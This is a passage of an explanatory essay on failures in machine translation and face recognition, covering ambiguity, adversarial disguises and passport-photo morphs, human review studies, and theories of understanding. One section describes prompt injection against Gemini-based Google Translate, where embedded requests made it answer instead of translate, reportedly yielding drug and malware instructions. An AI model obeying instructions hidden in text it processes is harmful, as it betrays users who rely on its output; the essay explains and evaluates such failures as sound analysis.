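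Reasoning made the problem worse in Qwen3, a model that can run with or without it. With no definition in the prompt, the two modes did about equally well, averaging 1.5 points with reasoning and 1.4 without. With the opposite definition, the averages were 0.4 with reasoning and 0.8 without. Sun and colleagues describe this as rationalising wrong information. That may be true of other cases, but in the goosebumps example the model seems to have just been following the instruction, because its output noted a conflict and didn't argue that the definition was correct.

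It is sometimes right for a system to follow the instructions it is given. NHK, for instance, needs a system to use its chosen name for the Senkaku Islands. But a human translator given a definition as odd as the one for goosebumps would probably check with the client. The model had the information to question the definition too, but a reader who saw only the final translation would not have known that anything was wrong. Testing a prompt that explicitly allows the model to reject a bad definition would help to show how much of the failure comes from the instruction.

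Further training can make a model less likely to follow false definitions, but it can also worsen its translations when the definitions are correct. Sun and colleagues trained the small Qwen2.5 model on examples that paired false definitions with correct translations. Its score on French idioms rose from 0.7 to 1.8 with opposite definitions but fell from 2.5 to 2.2 with correct ones. In Hindi, where the model had learned fewer idioms and depended more on the definitions, the score with correct definitions fell from 2.1 to 1.7.

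### From the 108-language survey to large language models

Teach You Backwards, a survey first published in 2019, assessed Google Translate across 108 languages. Its results varied greatly by language, with failure rates of 12.5% for Afrikaans and 70% for Zulu in translation from English. One of its standards, "Tarzan", requires only that a reader can get the gist. The author is a fierce critic of Google and develops his own dictionary and translation project, so he isn't a neutral tester. The survey also predates the Gemini version of Google Translate and many of the languages the service has since added.

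The book also summarises a test in the British Medical Journal in which Google Translate translated ten medical phrases into 26 languages. It got 57.7% of the 260 translations right, from 10% for Swahili to 90% for Portuguese. Several mistakes involved ambiguous words. "Your child has been fitting" uses a British term for having seizures, and only two of its 26 translations were right. The Swahili version said that the child was dead. The Polish version of a sentence about a husband donating his organs said that he could donate his tools.

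Hospital staff would understand "fitting" from the situation, but the translation service received only the sentence. The sentence still gave some context, since a child can hardly be "fitting" in the sense of suitable. It therefore isn't always clear whether a system ignored context or lacked it.

Ataee and colleagues note that most systems in the main translation task at the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation, which compares translation systems every year, were based on large language models. They still describe the models' translations as imperfect. Progress has also been uneven across languages. They cite a small 2023 study by Castilho and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 handled six kinds of context better than dedicated translation systems in three languages with plenty of training data, but not in Gaelic. That study used one sentence for each kind of context, so it is weak evidence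 about any one of them.

### One translation, several, or a question

When the source text doesn't specify a detail, the translation can sometimes leave it unspecified too. The Turkish "O bir doktor" can become "This person is a doctor", which is a little stiff but doesn't add a gender. This is harder in German, where the usual words are *Arzt* for a male doctor and *Ärztin* for a female one.

Another solution is to show several translations. In 2018 Google Translate began giving both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor" for this Turkish sentence. The alternatives that Google announced for its app in 2026 don't necessarily cover every possible meaning. A complete list can also get long. A sentence with three words that each have two possible meanings has up to

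2 × 2 × 2 = 8

translations, and most users won't want to compare eight sentences.

Asking the user is often better if the user wrote the source text. A nurse who types "How many shots did you take?" can say whether she means injections or drinks. Ataee and colleagues mention a 2023 method by Pilault and colleagues that feeds such questions and answers into a language model before it translates. But someone reading a letter in a foreign language usually can't say what its writer meant, so that reader needs to see both meanings or a note about the ambiguity.

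Too many questions would make a service tiresome. As a rough rule, a question is worth asking if

chance of a wrong translation × cost of the error > cost of the interruption

If the chance is 30%, as in the earlier example of the bat in the attic, an error has to be a little over three times as bad as the interruption. A question about drugs in an emergency room meets that condition, but a tourist's remark about a bat may not.

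The service also has to notice that the text is ambiguous. One way is to translate the same sentence several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and compare the meanings. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) measured this variation with semantic entropy. In a simple version, each meaning i appears in a share pᵢ of the translations, and

entropy = −∑ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

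If seven out of ten translations render "bat" as the animal and three as the object used to hit a ball, the entropy is about 0.88 bits. If all ten agree, it is 0.

Across both collections of Chinese sentences and all the models in the study, translations of ambiguous sentences had higher entropy than translations of unambiguous ones. The difference was generally smaller in models further trained to follow instructions, which are the kind most people use. These are averages, so they don't show that a service could pick out every ambiguous sentence. A model might also produce varied translations because it can't reliably translate a rare word. Asking the writer to choose between the translations may not help then.

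The opposite error is harder to catch. If a model has learned from its training data to treat every doctor as male, all ten translations of "O bir doktor" will use "he". The entropy will be 0, so a service that relies on entropy to detect ambiguity will never ask the user whether the doctor is a man or a woman.

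## Inputs made to deceive

An adversarial input is one that somebody designs to make a system fail. Most sentences in a challenge set are difficult too, but people could write them in earnest. Testers who collect enough ordinary photographs or texts can estimate how often a system fails on them. Someone designing an adversarial input instead searches until they find a failure, which proves that the failure exists but not that ordinary users will ever encounter it.

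A face recognition system can make almost no errors on ordinary visitors and still be fooled every time by an attacker. Suppose that one pattern in a billion, printed on a pair of glasses, makes the system mistake the wearer for a certain employee. Ordinary visitors are very unlikely to wear that pattern by chance, but an attacker who has found it can get in every morning. A failed attack is only weak evidence that a system is safe, because a better attack may exist.

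### Printed glasses and other disguises

In 2016 Sharif and colleagues put computed patterns on the frames of glasses so that face recognition software would miss the wearer or take them for someone else. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to hide from face recognition, treats this as the founding work on attacks with physical objects. Glasses cover only a small part of the face, so later researchers moved on to larger patches and stickers. (What such patterns imply about the features a network has learned is a matter for the section on theory.)

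*Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) distinguishes dodging, where the attacker only wants to avoid recognition, from impersonation, where the attacker wants to be recognized as a particular other person. Dodging should usually be easier, because the embedding can move away from the wearer's own in any direction, while impersonation has to bring it close to the target's. Even an ordinary mask or pair of sunglasses can cause a miss. A police search without a threshold always returns candidates, so if someone dodged successfully, investigators would get a list of other people rather than an empty list.

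Researchers usually design a pattern using a model whose parameters they know. A shop or police force uses a closed commercial product, so the pattern has to work on a model it was not designed for. According to the survey, this is a central challenge, and flat accessories are less effective against commercial systems. Anti-spoofing software, which checks that the camera sees a live face rather than a picture or a mask, can also detect these accessories. Textured three-dimensional shapes worn on the face have done better, evading four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access control systems in physical tests.

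*From Pixels to Reality* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test physical attacks on commercial cameras. It demonstrates such an attack, in which patterns shown on a phone screen let people evade recognition. This is evidence that closed systems are vulnerable, but a demonstration can't establish how many people could use the method successfully. *Adversarial Camouflage* notes that recent physical attacks often need special equipment or a design tailored to one person.

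Some attacks use a picture of a face instead of an abstract pattern. For example, an attacker can wear a T-shirt with a face on it, like those that happened to appear in NIST's mugshots. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which leading face recognition systems were highly vulnerable to this. The 57% success rate it cites for T-shirts with adversarial patterns comes from a test with YOLOv2, a general object detector, not a face recognition system. Skilled make-up can also make one person pass for another.

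*Ghost Attack* (2026) describes a newer disguise, based on a theatre illusion that uses a reflection to make a ghost appear on stage. The reflection adds another person's features to the face that the camera sees. The attack fooled face recognition, anti-spoofing software and blended-face detectors at the same time. The researchers built it from consumer electronics and report a high success rate against five face recognition models. All five were open-source, so the result may not hold for the commercial systems at borders. The apparatus also has to stand between the person and the camera, where staff would probably notice it.

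### Photographs that match two people

A morph is a photograph that blends two or more faces. If a passport contains a morph of two people, either of them may be able to travel on it. Someone who can't get a passport could have a lookalike apply for one with the morph, then travel on it themselves.

The geometry of embeddings shows why this can work. Suppose that the embeddings of two people are 80 degrees apart. Their similarity score, the cosine of that angle, is about 0.17, well below an invented threshold of 0.5. If the morph's embedding lies exactly halfway between theirs, it is 40 degrees from each:

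cos 40° ≈ 0.77

Both people now pass. A real morph will rarely land exactly in the middle, but it has some room for error. A stricter threshold would leave less room but reject more honest travellers.

To detect morphs, passport offices can use software that looks for traces of the blending, such as double edges or unusual fine texture. In some countries, however, applicants may submit a paper photograph, which the office scans. Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026), in *Printed and Scanned*, tested how printing and scanning affect these traces. They printed 204 genuine photographs and 5,483 morphs, made with six methods, and scanned them at two resolutions. They then ran eight detectors on the digital originals and on the scans.

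The table shows the equal error rate in percent, averaged over the six kinds of morph. This is the error rate at the setting where the share of morphs a detector misses equals the share of genuine photographs it wrongly flags. Guessing would give 50%. The first four rows show a selection of the eight detectors.

| Detector | Digital | Scanned at 300 DPI | Scanned at 600 DPI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
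| SelfMAD++ | 1.06 | 8.41 | 7.27 |
| FD-MAD | 5.10 | 75.58 | 77.51 |
| OrthoMAD | 8.70 | 30.38 | 32.78 |
| MADation (ViT-B) | 11.89 | 56.16 | 53.56 |
| Average of all eight | 11.00 | 41.72 | 41.85 |

All eight detectors got worse, and a sharper scan didn't help on average. With a second scanner, the average was still 39% to 40%, so the loss seems to come from printing and scanning themselves. Printing turns the picture into a pattern of ink dots, which disturbs the fine detail that many detectors examine.

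The detectors performed very differently, although their average of 42% is close to guessing. SelfMAD++ worked fairly well. FD-MAD did far worse than guessing, because it tended to rate genuine photographs as more suspicious than morphs. For three of the six kinds of morph, its error rate at 600 DPI was 100%, meaning that it rated every genuine photograph as more suspicious than every morph. FD-MAD is Paulo and colleagues' own detector, which makes this part of their result more credible.

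Printing and scanning did not make the morphs much less effective against face recognition. Paulo and colleagues tested four recognition networks at a threshold that accepts one in 1,000 pairs of strangers. For every kind of morph, the networks accepted at least 81% of the scanned morphs, and in some cases more than 99%. Some morphs did better after scanning. They suggest that the process smooths away fine traces of blending but preserves the broad shape of the face, which recognition can still use.

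Even the best of these detectors would be hard to use alone. Suppose a passport office receives a million scanned photographs, and 100 of them are morphs (an invented figure). With its error rate of 7.27%, SelfMAD++ would catch about 93 morphs but also flag about 73,000 honest applicants. Staff would have to check nearly 800 photographs for each morph they found.

Paulo and colleagues used only one printer, and the detectors had been trained only on digital images. Training on printed photographs might recover much of the lost accuracy. An office can also avoid the problem by taking the photograph itself. Because the study used photographs made in a laboratory, it can't show how many criminals submit morphs.

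### Text that Google Translate answered

In February 2026, some users found that Google Translate would answer questions in a text instead of just translating it. The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* credits a Tumblr user with the discovery. Phonandroid's *Google Traduction se met curieusement à discuter avec les utilisateurs* reproduces another user's February 6 post on X that shows the same behavior. In these examples, the text contained a question and a request to answer it. According to The Decoder, a third user obtained instructions for making drugs and malware this way.

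Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reports that the chatting happened only in Advanced mode, which uses Gemini, and apparently only between certain languages. Switching to Classic mode prevented it. Some people who tried to reproduce the behavior got an ordinary translation, and others saw it on a computer but not on a phone. Google was gradually rolling out Gemini and running more than one translation model at the time, which may explain these differences. The results may also have varied by chance, because the same text did not always produce an answer.

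The evidence is mostly screenshots and users' reports. People post the attempts that work, so the screenshots can't be used to estimate a success rate, but several people saw the behavior independently, which is enough to show that it existed. The system's answers about itself are much less reliable. They identified it as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but as The Decoder points out, a model's answer about its version isn't good evidence.

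Google had not commented when Android Authority and Phonandroid published their articles, and it does not appear to have made a public statement about the case since. In April, Gavish (2026), a member of Google's AI security team, discussed the same type of attack on Workspace, Google's office software, in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. Gavish wrote that it is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". The remark was about products that use language models in general, and Gavish was not discussing Translate.

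### One channel for text and instructions

A prompt injection is an instruction placed in text that a model is only supposed to process. It can work because a large language model receives the translation service's instruction and the user's text as one sequence of tokens. If the text also contains an instruction, the model may follow it.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares this with databases. A programmer can send a database a command and a user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation ("there is only ever 'next token'"), so the NCSC thinks a complete fix may never be possible. Services can put markers around the user's text, but the model has to interpret the markers too. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*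 (2026) calls such markers useful but not a hard security boundary.

Older translation models could hallucinate, but they did not have this problem. Developers trained them to translate, not to follow instructions in general, so "Answer this question" was another sentence to translate. Their input contained no instructions, except for a language code in some models. In *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) used one such model, mBART-50, to prepare their test questions because that model "has no tendency to answer questions".

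Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, compared many systems from that year's Conference on Machine Translation. They gave the systems questions to translate, with and without an added instruction to answer them instead. One measure was whether the output ended in a question mark, as a translated question should and an answer usually doesn't. GPT-4o-mini also judged whether each output was an answer. The table shows the results, in percent, for the simplest added instruction.

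| Type of system | Question mark, plain question | Question mark, added instruction | Judged to be an answer, added instruction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| General language models | 98 | 62 | 46 |
| Language models specialised in translation | 98 | 95 | 26 |
| Commercial online translators | 100 | 94 | 14 |
| Other systems | 78 | 72 | 22 |

The last column probably overstates the problem. The judge labeled 6% or 7% of outputs as answers even when nobody had added an instruction. It also labeled 26% of the specialised models' outputs as answers, although 95% of their outputs ended in a question mark. By either measure, the general models were the easiest to divert. Like the general models, the specialised models receive instruction and text through one channel, so the shared channel can't be the whole explanation. A model must also have a strong tendency to follow any request in the text, and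 training on translation seems to weaken this tendency.

The commercial translators did well in 2024, but those results are weak evidence about Google Translate today because Google brought in Gemini in 2025. Sun and Miceli-Barone tested even older models in their earlier study. In some of their tests, the largest version of GPT-3 was easier to divert than smaller ones, but two later GPT-3.5 models reversed the trend.

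Ordinary translation scores can fail to show that a system has answered a question instead of translating it. In one of Sun and Miceli-Barone's examples, the source text was a question about which movies were still banned in Australia for being offensive. A good translation scored 23 on BLEU, while an output that answered the question scored 39 because it happened to share more word sequences with the reference translation.

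In the Google Translate case, the people who typed the instructions also read the output, so nobody was deceived. The risk is greater when one person writes the text and another depends on the translation. A landlord could add a line to a contract that makes the system leave out a clause, and a tenant who can't read the original would not notice. The February reports describe no such case.

The same failure can happen when nobody intends it. *IndicIFEval* (2026) describes using a translation model to translate harmless test prompts from English into Indian languages. When a prompt contained a word such as "summarize", the model sometimes carried out the task in the target language instead of translating the prompt. Sun and Miceli-Barone found that models sometimes answered plain questions instead of translating them, even when the questions contained no added instruction, and especially when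 they were in English. Ordinary users could therefore encounter this failure, for example when they translate an exam paper or an email that asks for a summary.

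## Studies of people who check the machine's output

Organisations that use these systems often defend them by saying a person makes the final decision. The Home Office, for example, relies on trained operators to catch its face search software's errors. This safeguard works only if people can do the task themselves and notice when the machine gets it wrong. Psychologists have tested both abilities for faces. Whether people notice errors is harder to study in translation, because many people who depend on the output can't read one of the two languages.

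### Passport officers and students

Comparing strangers' faces is harder than recognising friends, which most people do easily even from bad photographs. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 officers at their desks in the Sydney passport office. Students came up one at a time, and the officer compared each with a photograph on a laptop. It showed either that student or a similar-looking one of the same sex. The officers had ten seconds to decide. They rejected 6% of the valid photographs and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones.

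Real impostors might do better than those in the study. The valid photographs were only a few days old, and the researchers had to pick each false one from a group of 17 people. Someone who buys a stolen passport can look for a closer resemblance.

A second test compared 27 officers with 38 students on pairs of photographs, many of them taken years apart. Participants were right 71% of the time when both pictures showed the same person and 89% of the time when they showed different people. The officers took longer than the students but were not significantly more accurate overall.

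On a test where guessing would give 50%, some officers made no mistakes and others scored below 70%. Years in the job did not predict who did well. White and colleagues suggest that officers don't learn from experience because they rarely find out whether they were right.

Half of the pairs in such tests usually show two different people, but very few travellers carry someone else's passport. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed about 25% of mismatched pairs when these made up half of the test, and nearly 50% when they made up a tenth. The 14% from Sydney may therefore understate how often staff at a real passport counter miss a mismatch.

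### Why a gallery search is harder to review

Suppose a reviewer would mistake one stranger in 10,000 for the person in the probe image. A gallery of a million people contains about 100 such strangers. If the software's similarity scores match the reviewer's judgments, every face on a list of eight could be one of them.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested how well people check the matches that such software suggests. They used an older version of Cognitec's software to search more than a million Australian passport photographs, and showed participants a list of the eight most similar faces for each probe image. In half of the lists, they replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older picture of the person in the probe image. Participants had to pick the matching face or say that nobody matched.

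Passport staff who reviewed such lists as part of their daily work were right 48% of the time, as were untrained people. A group of seven specialist examiners managed 69%. Because half of the lists did not contain the right person, somebody who answered "nobody" every time would have scored 50%, slightly better than the regular staff. (That person would also never have caught a fraudulent application.)

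In an older experiment, researchers chose the lineups by hand from a much smaller collection, and people made errors about 30% of the time. The photographs in that experiment were taken only minutes apart, while the adults' passport pictures were nearly ten years apart on average. But ageing can't explain the errors on lists without the right person, since those lists had no older picture of the person to recognise. White and colleagues attribute those errors to software finding strangers in a large gallery who look more like the person.

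Another of their results fits this explanation, although they had not set out to test it. Participants did slightly better on non-Caucasian faces (52%) than on Caucasian ones (48%), the opposite of what earlier studies of people would suggest. About three quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had more Caucasian faces to choose a lookalike from.

The examiners did better because they chose the wrong person less often, though they overlooked the right person about as often as everyone else. People with a natural talent for recognizing faces, called super-recognizers, may do as well as examiners. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that seven of them scored 76% on a candidate-list test, compared with 69% for examiners and 46% for students. With such small groups, the gap between the super-recognizers and the examiners could be due to chance.

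### Examiners, algorithms and the two together

Forensic examiners normally have much longer to compare faces than a passport officer does. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave professionals and super-recognizers three months to judge difficult pairs of faces, while students judged the same pairs in one session. There were 20 pairs, according to NIST. Participants rated each pair from −3 (certainly different people) to +3 (certainly the same person), and four algorithms scored the same pairs.

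The study measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random pair showing the same person gets a higher rating than a random pair showing two different people. A tie counts as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Group or algorithm | Number of people | AUC (median for people) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Forensic face examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
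| Face reviewers, who work faster | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognizers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2015 | – | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2016 | – | 0.76 |
| First algorithm from 2017 | – | 0.85 |
| Second algorithm from 2017 | – | 0.96 |

In two years, the algorithms improved from the level of a student to slightly above the median examiner. But individual performance varied widely, and each of the three specialist groups included at least one person who did worse than the median student. A job title is therefore weak evidence that a particular examiner is right. An FBI examiner, for example, mistakenly supported the identification of Steve Talley as a bank robber, as UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) recounts.

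The researchers then converted the algorithm's scores to the same scale and averaged them with each examiner's ratings. Suppose an examiner gives +1 to a pair showing the same person and +2 to a pair showing two different people, which ranks them wrongly. If the algorithm gives +2 and −3, the averages are 1.5 and −0.5, and the ranking is correct. With the best algorithm, the median AUC of these combinations was 1, which was better than averaging two examiners' ratings.

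The median of 1, which UNSW calls perfect accuracy, means only that at least half of the examiners ranked all the pairs correctly with the algorithm's help. The test also used only 20 pairs. The University of Maryland, where several of the researchers worked, had an interest in the result because it was applying for a patent that covered both 2017 algorithms.

Adding the 2015 algorithm did not help the examiners, who were much more accurate than it was. By the same logic, a person who is much less accurate than a current algorithm may do little to improve its results.

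### How a displayed answer changes people's judgement

The examiners in that experiment never saw the algorithm's scores, but in practice a reviewer usually knows that the software has suggested a match. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, studied the effect of this knowledge. They gave 376 volunteers in Maryland twelve difficult pairs of faces on paper and excluded 33 people who got a pair of celebrities wrong. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", supposedly from a computer or another person. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the other half, so the labels contained no information about the right answer.

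| Label | Same-person pairs judged the same | Different-person pairs judged the same |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

The volunteers accepted about 50% more false matches when the label said "same person" than when it said "different people". The label had the same effect whether it supposedly came from a computer or a person, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than a computer's.

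One explanation is that the label distracted people from the faces. To test this, Howard and colleagues separated two quantities:

sensitivity = z(hits) − z(false matches)

criterion = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false matches)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Sensitivity measures how well people can tell the two kinds of pair apart, and the criterion measures how much resemblance they require before they answer "same". Sensitivity was 1.24 with the label "same person" and 1.38 with "different people", a difference within the margin of error, so there is no clear sign that the label distracted people. The criterion was 0.05 with "same person" and 0.27 with "different people". The label therefore worked like a change of threshold in the software. People told the pairs apart about as well with either label, but they needed less resemblance to answer "same" when the label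 was "same person".

This makes a confirmation weaker evidence, but not worthless. When volunteers saw no label, an answer of "same" multiplied the odds that the pair showed one person by 0.70 / 0.19 ≈ 3.7. When the label said "same person", that answer multiplied the odds by 0.72 / 0.25 ≈ 2.9. People rely on the label more when faces are masked, according to *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022). This is a problem because covered faces are also harder for the algorithm.

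### Copying the system and correcting it

Studies with random labels show that people can be swayed, but a real system is usually right, so it makes sense to follow it. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, simulated a system that was right on 72 of 78 pairs of faces (92.3%) and told the 129 participants so. Participants saw each pair for two, five or ten seconds and gave an answer. They then saw the system's answer and could change their own.

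Working alone, participants were right 65% of the time. With the system's help they were right 79% of the time, but they would have scored 92% if they had copied all of its answers. On the six pairs that the system got wrong, seeing its answer lowered their accuracy by 31% to 45%, depending on how long they had seen the photographs.

The published counts suggest, as a rough estimate, that people who disagreed with the system switched to its answer about half the time when it was right and about 40% of the time when it was wrong. Their decision to switch therefore depended only slightly on whether the system was right. People who had called their first answer a guess switched most often, and those who had been certain rarely did.

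The experiment was a hard test of human oversight. The photographs disappeared before the system's answer appeared, so participants couldn't look at them again. The researchers also created the system's errors on pairs close to its threshold, which are likely to be difficult for people too. Still, the result shows a conflict in what organisations ask of reviewers. The easiest way to be accurate with a good system is to copy its answers, but reviewers who do so will never catch its errors.

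Mueller and colleagues used a real algorithm instead of inventing errors, and it got all 160 of their face pairs right. They told participants in London that it had been over 99.9% accurate on similar tests, but none of the participants scored 100% with its help. One group saw a similarity score and the other saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups were equally accurate, but the one that saw only the verdict leaned more toward "match" and was too confident on difficult pairs, so showing the score seems worthwhile.

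### The claim of human parity in translation

In 2018, Microsoft researchers claimed that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English, meaning that raters who scored individual sentences found no significant difference in quality between its translations and those of professionals.

Läubli and colleagues tested the claim again later that year. They had professional translators compare the system's output with human translations, either as isolated sentences or as whole documents. The translators preferred the human version more strongly when they saw whole documents.

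A rater who sees only one sentence lacks the same context as a system that translates one sentence at a time. If the system writes "He will resign on Monday" about a woman introduced in an earlier paragraph, the rater can notice the error only by reading that paragraph. The rater also can't notice when the system translates a company's name differently from one sentence to the next, since each sentence looks fine alone.

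The original claim was therefore as much about the kind of test as about the system. Current language models can process a whole document and may have closed some of the gap that Läubli and colleagues found. Testing this requires showing raters the whole document too, which takes more of their time.

Cost generally limits human evaluation. *AI Post-Editing in Production* (Nunziatini and Speroni, 2026) evaluates a language model that corrects machine translations from English into ten languages. Automatic metrics scored 71,262 segments (a segment is typically about a sentence), but 60 professional translators assessed only 6,618 of them, or about 9%. Both researchers work for Welocalize, a translation company, so the evaluation isn't independent, though it has the advantage of using texts that customers ordered.

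### Physicians who can't read the translation

Physicians often can't read the translated instructions they give patients. In 2023, Mehandru and colleagues studied physicians deciding whether a machine translation of emergency department discharge instructions was good enough to show to a patient. They compared two aids. One was a quality estimate, which is a program's prediction of how good a translation is, made without a reference translation. The other was a back-translation, which is the output translated back into the original language.

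The quality estimates helped physicians rely on good translations and reject bad ones. Back-translation helped them detect more of the clinically harmful errors, many of which the quality estimates missed.

That difference makes sense. A translation that tells the patient to take a tablet with food instead of without it may be nearly perfect by most measures, so a program can easily rate it as good. But a physician who reads "with food" in the back-translation sees the error at once, because the physician knows what the instruction should say, even though they can't translate better than the machine.

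Back-translation misses some errors, though. If the system translates the bat in the attic as the wrong kind of bat, translating it back may well produce "bat" again, and the English looks perfect. The Turkish "O bir doktor" can become "He is a doctor" and return as "O bir doktor", which hides the added gender. Newer models may also repair an awkward translation on the way back, much as they repair typing errors. The second translation can also introduce a mistake when the first was correct. A clean back-translation is therefore weaker evidence of a correct translation than a strange one is of an error.

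The French researcher François Yvon thinks the real breakthrough will come when systems can indicate when their output is uncertain, Realtid reports. Quality estimates attempt this, but they are useful only if they are low for the most serious errors, such as a wrong dose.

### Bilingual editors and 119 Wikipedia articles

People who read both languages can compare a translation with its source. The Open Knowledge Association (OKA) pays translators to check and publish Wikipedia translations that a language model has drafted. *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), by OKA's founder, describes a study of this process that covered 119 articles in ten language pairs and 1,068 hours of work, or about nine hours per article.

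The translators changed 27% of the generated text before publication. Of their corrections, 74% fixed problems the AI had introduced and 26% fixed weaknesses in the original article. Between 5% and 6% of the errors altered the meaning.

The last figure is a share of the errors, not of the sentences, so about one error in eighteen changed what the text said. Without the total number of errors, one can't calculate how many such errors an average article contained. The 27% isn't an error rate, because it includes changes to the wording and to faults that were already in the source.

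OKA studied its own work, although the Swiss Wikimedia organisation supported the study. OKA has reasons to show both that its translators are necessary and that their articles are reliable. The figures also count only what the translators corrected, so an error they overlooked looks the same in the data as a correct sentence. An independent study of the same design would have this problem too.

Wikipedia editors found hallucinations in OKA's AI translations, according to 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles*. OKA's founder acknowledges that some citations were fabricated and that some translators clearly hadn't read their own output. In the most serious case, a translator added material that was not in the source and cited a page about something else. The founder argues that the AI draft made the translator's bad decision easier to overlook.

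He also points out that editors flagged well under 1% of OKA's 10,000 articles for such problems. This is somewhat reassuring, but the figure includes only problems that somebody noticed, and few readers compare a translation with its source. OKA already paid translators by the hour so that they had no reason to rush. It now tells them to leave out any sentence whose sources they haven't checked, and it is testing a second language model that compares the translation with the original. The second model can help if it makes different mistakes from the first, but it will miss the error if both misread the same idiom.

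### When checking helps

People add most when they have information that the machine lacked. The physician knows the treatment, and a police officer can find out that a suspect lives hundreds of miles away. People add much less when they only look again at the same two photographs. Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that people and algorithms tend to find the same pairs difficult, so when the software mistakes a stranger for the suspect, the reviewer has a good chance of making the same mistake. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a human in the loop is not enough, because the software is often more accurate than the person and makes its errors on the hard cases.

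A reviewer who compares the faces before seeing the machine's answer gives a more independent opinion. This is difficult with a gallery search, because the reviewer already knows that the software found every face on the list similar. A police force could mix the photo and its suggested match with other pairs and give them all to a second examiner who doesn't know which pair came from the search. For translation, an editor could read the source paragraph and decide what it means before looking at the machine's draft.

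People differ so much in how well they do the checking, and experience alone doesn't seem to help, so White and colleagues recommend choosing staff by testing them on the task. They also suggest inserting known matches into the lists that staff review at work. This would measure how often reviewers miss a match under real conditions, and telling reviewers their results would give them the feedback they now lack. A translation office could do the same by planting a few known errors in its drafts.

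## Theory: what the failures show about pattern matching and understanding

People who see a translation go badly wrong often conclude that the system doesn't understand the text. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. A system that understood this text would not make this error.
2. The system makes the error.
3. So the system does not understand the text.

Anyone can check whether a translation system made an error. The dispute is about whether a system that understood the text could have made the same error, and the answer depends on the error. A reader can't tell from "He found a bat in the attic" which kind of bat the writer meant, so a wrong guess isn't evidence that the system failed to understand the sentence. Translating "a shot of whiskey" as a gunshot is stronger evidence, because the word "whiskey" makes the meaning clear.

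Philosophers disagree about what understanding is. In arguments about translation, the word usually means working out what situation a text describes, using knowledge about such situations. The rival explanation, pattern matching, is that the system relies on regularities in its training data, such as which words tend to occur together, without grasping what the words stand for.

The argument proves less than people often think. Someone who has never seen a cricket match may misread "He was standing at silly point" (a fielding position) and still understand English well. Similarly, a translation error is evidence only about how a system handled that text. To show that translation systems understand nothing, a critic needs to explain why their design rules out understanding.

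### Bar-Hillel's box

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960), an early critic of machine translation, gave a short text in which a boy looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play. Readers choose the enclosure because they know a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could make the same choice.

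Many researchers at the time hoped that context would solve such problems. The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that a program could determine the meaning of a word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, because it requires knowing how big pens are, and that information isn't in the surrounding words. He compared "The pen was in the inkstand" with "The inkstand was in the pen." The two sentences contain the same words, so a program that picks the French word for "pen" from the words around it will write *plume*, the writing instrument, in both, and the second translation will be wrong.

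Bar-Hillel's colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He thought this hopeless, because the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia" and the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine and so on. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them, and he knew of no serious proposal for a machine that would do the same.

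Bar-Hillel predicted an error from something machines lacked, whereas the argument from failure infers from an error that something is lacking. A correct translation would therefore refute his prediction without showing that the machine understood anything. His aim was also practical. He admitted that he didn't know how often such sentences occur and that a whole article might contain none, but he concluded that a person should edit the output. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) went further and wrote that the quality of fully automatic translation would "never approach" that of qualified human translators.

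### Hofstadter's towels and Mitchell's barrier

In *The Shallowness of Google Translate*, the cognitive scientist Hofstadter (2018) tested the neural version of Google Translate, then still fairly new, on an English passage about a couple who own two of everything: his car and her car, his towels and her towels. French possessives agree with the thing owned, so *sa voiture* can mean either "his car" or "her car". Google Translate produced "sa voiture et sa voiture", which loses the contrast. Hofstadter then wrote his own French version, with *sa voiture à elle* for her car and *sa voiture à lui* for his, and Google Translate translated it back into English as "his own car and his own car".

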